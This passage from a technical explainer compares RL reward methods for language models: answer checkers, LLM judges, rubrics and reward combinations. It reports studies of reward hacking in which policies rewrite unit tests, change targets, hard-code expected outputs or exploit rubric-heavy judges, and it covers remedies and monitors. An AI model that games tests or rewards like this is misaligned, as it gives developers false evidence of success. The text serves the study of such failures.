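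Skills learned this way don't carry over well to tasks that no program can check. In the same comparison, the methods' scores differed by 19 points on school mathematics but by an average of less than half a point on tests of general reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports that public models trained mainly for mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than models of similar size trained against a learned reward model. The models also differed in many other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

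Bhaskar and colleagues' method trains a model to write out long reasoning, as is common in mathematics training, but still uses a reward model to score the final answer. After a short round of supervised training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an average chat score of 19.4, which the method raised to 44.0. Training with the same reward model but without the written reasoning produced a score of 35.8. Language models judged these chats, so the size of the gain for human readers is uncertain.

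### How policies exploit incomplete checks

A verifiable reward is still a proxy. Shang and colleagues point out that answer checkers usually ignore intermediate steps and sometimes misread correct answers, and that unit tests never cover every case. A policy can also attack the test itself.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment to measure this. The policy is given some numbers and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, a correct solution is 3 × 7 + 5. The policy writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the target to 15 and submitting 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check against the original problem gives the true reward, which training never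 uses.

Of eight public models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat by using the loophole. The results changed when training began with supervised examples. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated, usually after failing to find a solution. Filtering by the test couldn't remove these examples because they were written to pass it.

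After this supervised stage, the models almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had begun to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems when it always chose its most probable next word, and on 85% under ordinary sampling. It nearly always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, so the examples made cheating likely only in some models.

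Removing the cheating examples before supervised training worked best. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other remedy. Penalising detected cheating during reinforcement learning also worked, even though a cheating answer still received a higher reward than one that failed without cheating. Telling the policy not to change the test reduced cheating too, but with the stricter wording of that instruction, the policy stopped solving problems altogether.

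The team tested these remedies only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the filtering relied on an exact check of every example. Such a check is easy in an arithmetic game, but in a real software project the developer may have no better check than the tests that the policy has learned to exploit. However, the filtering happens only once, before training, so a developer can check each example more thoroughly than would be possible during reinforcement learning.

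Making the test file read-only would close this loophole, but training also increased cheating on tasks where the policy couldn't edit the tests. A language model monitor checked solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for ones that merely hard-coded the expected outputs. Among the solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share flagged by the monitor rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. These figures are rough, because the monitor's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial. A penalty during the original training cut the rate to 15%.

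### Partial credit

A program can also give a misleading reward when the policy isn't exploiting flaws in it. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues with two formatting constraints, giving half a point for each could leave the policy meeting only the easier one, as their theory of stalling predicts.

Neither partial credit nor an all-or-nothing reward is always better. Suppose a policy meets an easy constraint 80% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, independently. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.425. The 76% of answers that meet only the easy constraint earn 0.5, which is above average, so training reinforces them. With an all-or-nothing reward, training reinforces only the 4% of answers that meet both constraints, but a group of eight answers has just a 28% chance of containing one. If the policy met the hard constraint only 0.5% of the time, that chance would fall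 to about 3%, and nearly all the computing would be wasted. Measuring how often the starting policy meets each constraint is therefore a first step that takes little computing, though it is not a reliable guide by itself.

### Language models as judges

A generative reward model can handle tasks that no program can check. *R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun and two universities, describes a typical procedure. Before training, another model writes a reference answer to each prompt. During training, the reward model reads the prompt, the reference and the policy's new answer, writes a comparison and names the better answer. The policy gets +1 if its answer wins and −1 otherwise. It also gets −1 if its answer is longer than the reference by more than a set limit, which is between 40% and 60% depending on the reference's length.

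A judge may not need training. When an untrained copy of the 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B, was the judge, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.1. But training the judge can help, as it did in the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues.

The judge needs more computation and memory traffic per answer because it has to write. Suppose the prompt, each answer and the written comparison are all 500 tokens long. A conventional reward model with 14 billion parameters reads 1,000 tokens, which takes 28 trillion operations. A generative judge of the same size reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500, which takes 56 trillion. The difference in memory traffic is larger. Writing a batch of comparisons requires moving the judge's 28 GB of weights 500 times, or 14,000 GB, while the conventional model has to move its weights once. Both computation and memory traffic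 increase further if the judge reasons at length before giving a verdict.

### Written rubrics

A rubric splits the judgement into smaller criteria. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming a dangerous drug interaction, 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor and 2 for asking about the dose. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the points. An answer that meets only the first two earns 8 out of 10 points, or a reward of 0.8.

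In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 500 prompts whose rubrics averaged 26 criteria. Their judge wrote an explanation and a verdict for every criterion. If each criterion takes 40 tokens, the judge writes more than 1,000 tokens on average for each answer the policy produces, so developers have a strong reason to use a judge that is cheap to run.

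The Scale AI team compared a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with each. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

That gap widened once the policy started to exploit it. At regular intervals, the team measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge the whole panel rejected. With the cheap judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the expensive judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

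A better judge couldn't correct a fault in the rubrics themselves. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be wrong or bloated.

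*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus the judge's biases plus noise, and defines exploitation as growth in the bias term. Mahmoud and colleagues' result suggests that this definition is incomplete, because a policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. But their evidence comes from language models, and people didn't compare the finished answers.

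They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The cheap judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

Changing the rubric during training is another defence that adds almost no overhead. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Scores from a stronger judge rose modestly, by up to 3% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a research one.

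### Checking the judge's reasoning

Lai and colleagues traced one serious failure to judges that reach the right verdict for a bad reason. They trained the same Qwen3-8B policy separately with two public judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by no more than 0.6 points. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests.

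In their example of a bad reason, a user froze during a presentation. The better answer offers sympathy and practical advice, and the worse one is cold and clinical. A judge picks the better answer because it has bullet points. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained with the judge can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a cold answer.

To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark comparison, drawing on human comments where they existed. Gemini then checked whether a judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference as the reference. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with the wrong reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The two judges differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that bad reasoning caused the collapse.

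A training experiment provides better evidence. It compared two ways of training judges. One rewarded every correct verdict, and the other, R-Align, rewarded a correct verdict only when its explanation also matched the reference. GPT-OSS-120B checked the explanations because Gemini would have cost too much. The table shows how often each judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had the wrong reason, and the average benchmark score of the policy trained with that judge.

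| Judge | Correct verdicts with the wrong reason | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| *None (starting policy)* | – | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone barely helped the policy, but also checking the reasons added about two points at both sizes. The gains were all in general conversation. The best policy improved from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard but scored slightly below the starting policy on all five tests of mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions.

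Across the judges in the study, the share of comparisons in which a judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's average score. For verdict accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38. These figures come from only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same model, so other studies need to confirm them.

The extra check adds work only while the judge is being trained. It requires a good reference explanation for every comparison, and few datasets contain explanations written by humans. Gemini wrote the references and also decided whether explanations matched them, so the method partly rewards a judge for reasoning like Gemini. In a small test of 53 cases, though, Gemini's decisions agreed closely with those of human annotators.

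### Choosing a substitute for each task

DPO suits a developer who wants a moderate improvement and has a good set of comparisons but little hardware. It is worth testing several versions saved during the first pass through the data, because the best one may come early. For larger gains in chat, there is better evidence for generating fresh answers and scoring them with a reward model or a judge.

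Verifiable rewards are the best choice for mathematics with definite answers, for code with thorough tests that the policy can't edit, and for instructions such as word limits. Rubrics suit fields such as medicine, where experts can say what an answer must contain, if the developer can afford a strong judge and also has people or models compare answers without the rubric. For general writing and advice, a generative judge is a reasonable alternative to a conventional reward model. None of these experiments compared the two at equal cost, so there is no strong reason to replace a conventional reward model that already works.

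Most products must handle several of these tasks, so developers often combine rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues used DPO with newly generated answers to test combinations of an answer checker for mathematics and the Athene reward model for chat.

| Rewards used | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| *None (starting policy)* | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Answer checker only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Reward model only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
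| Answer checker, then reward model | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Reward model, then answer checker | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training only against the reward model made the policy worse at mathematics than it was at the start, and doing so after mathematics training erased all the gains from that training. Using both rewards together, or finishing with the answer checker, preserved most of the improvement in both mathematics and chat. The combined runs could last much longer than the chat-only run. This may explain some of their higher chat scores, but it doesn't explain the loss in mathematics when the reward model came last.
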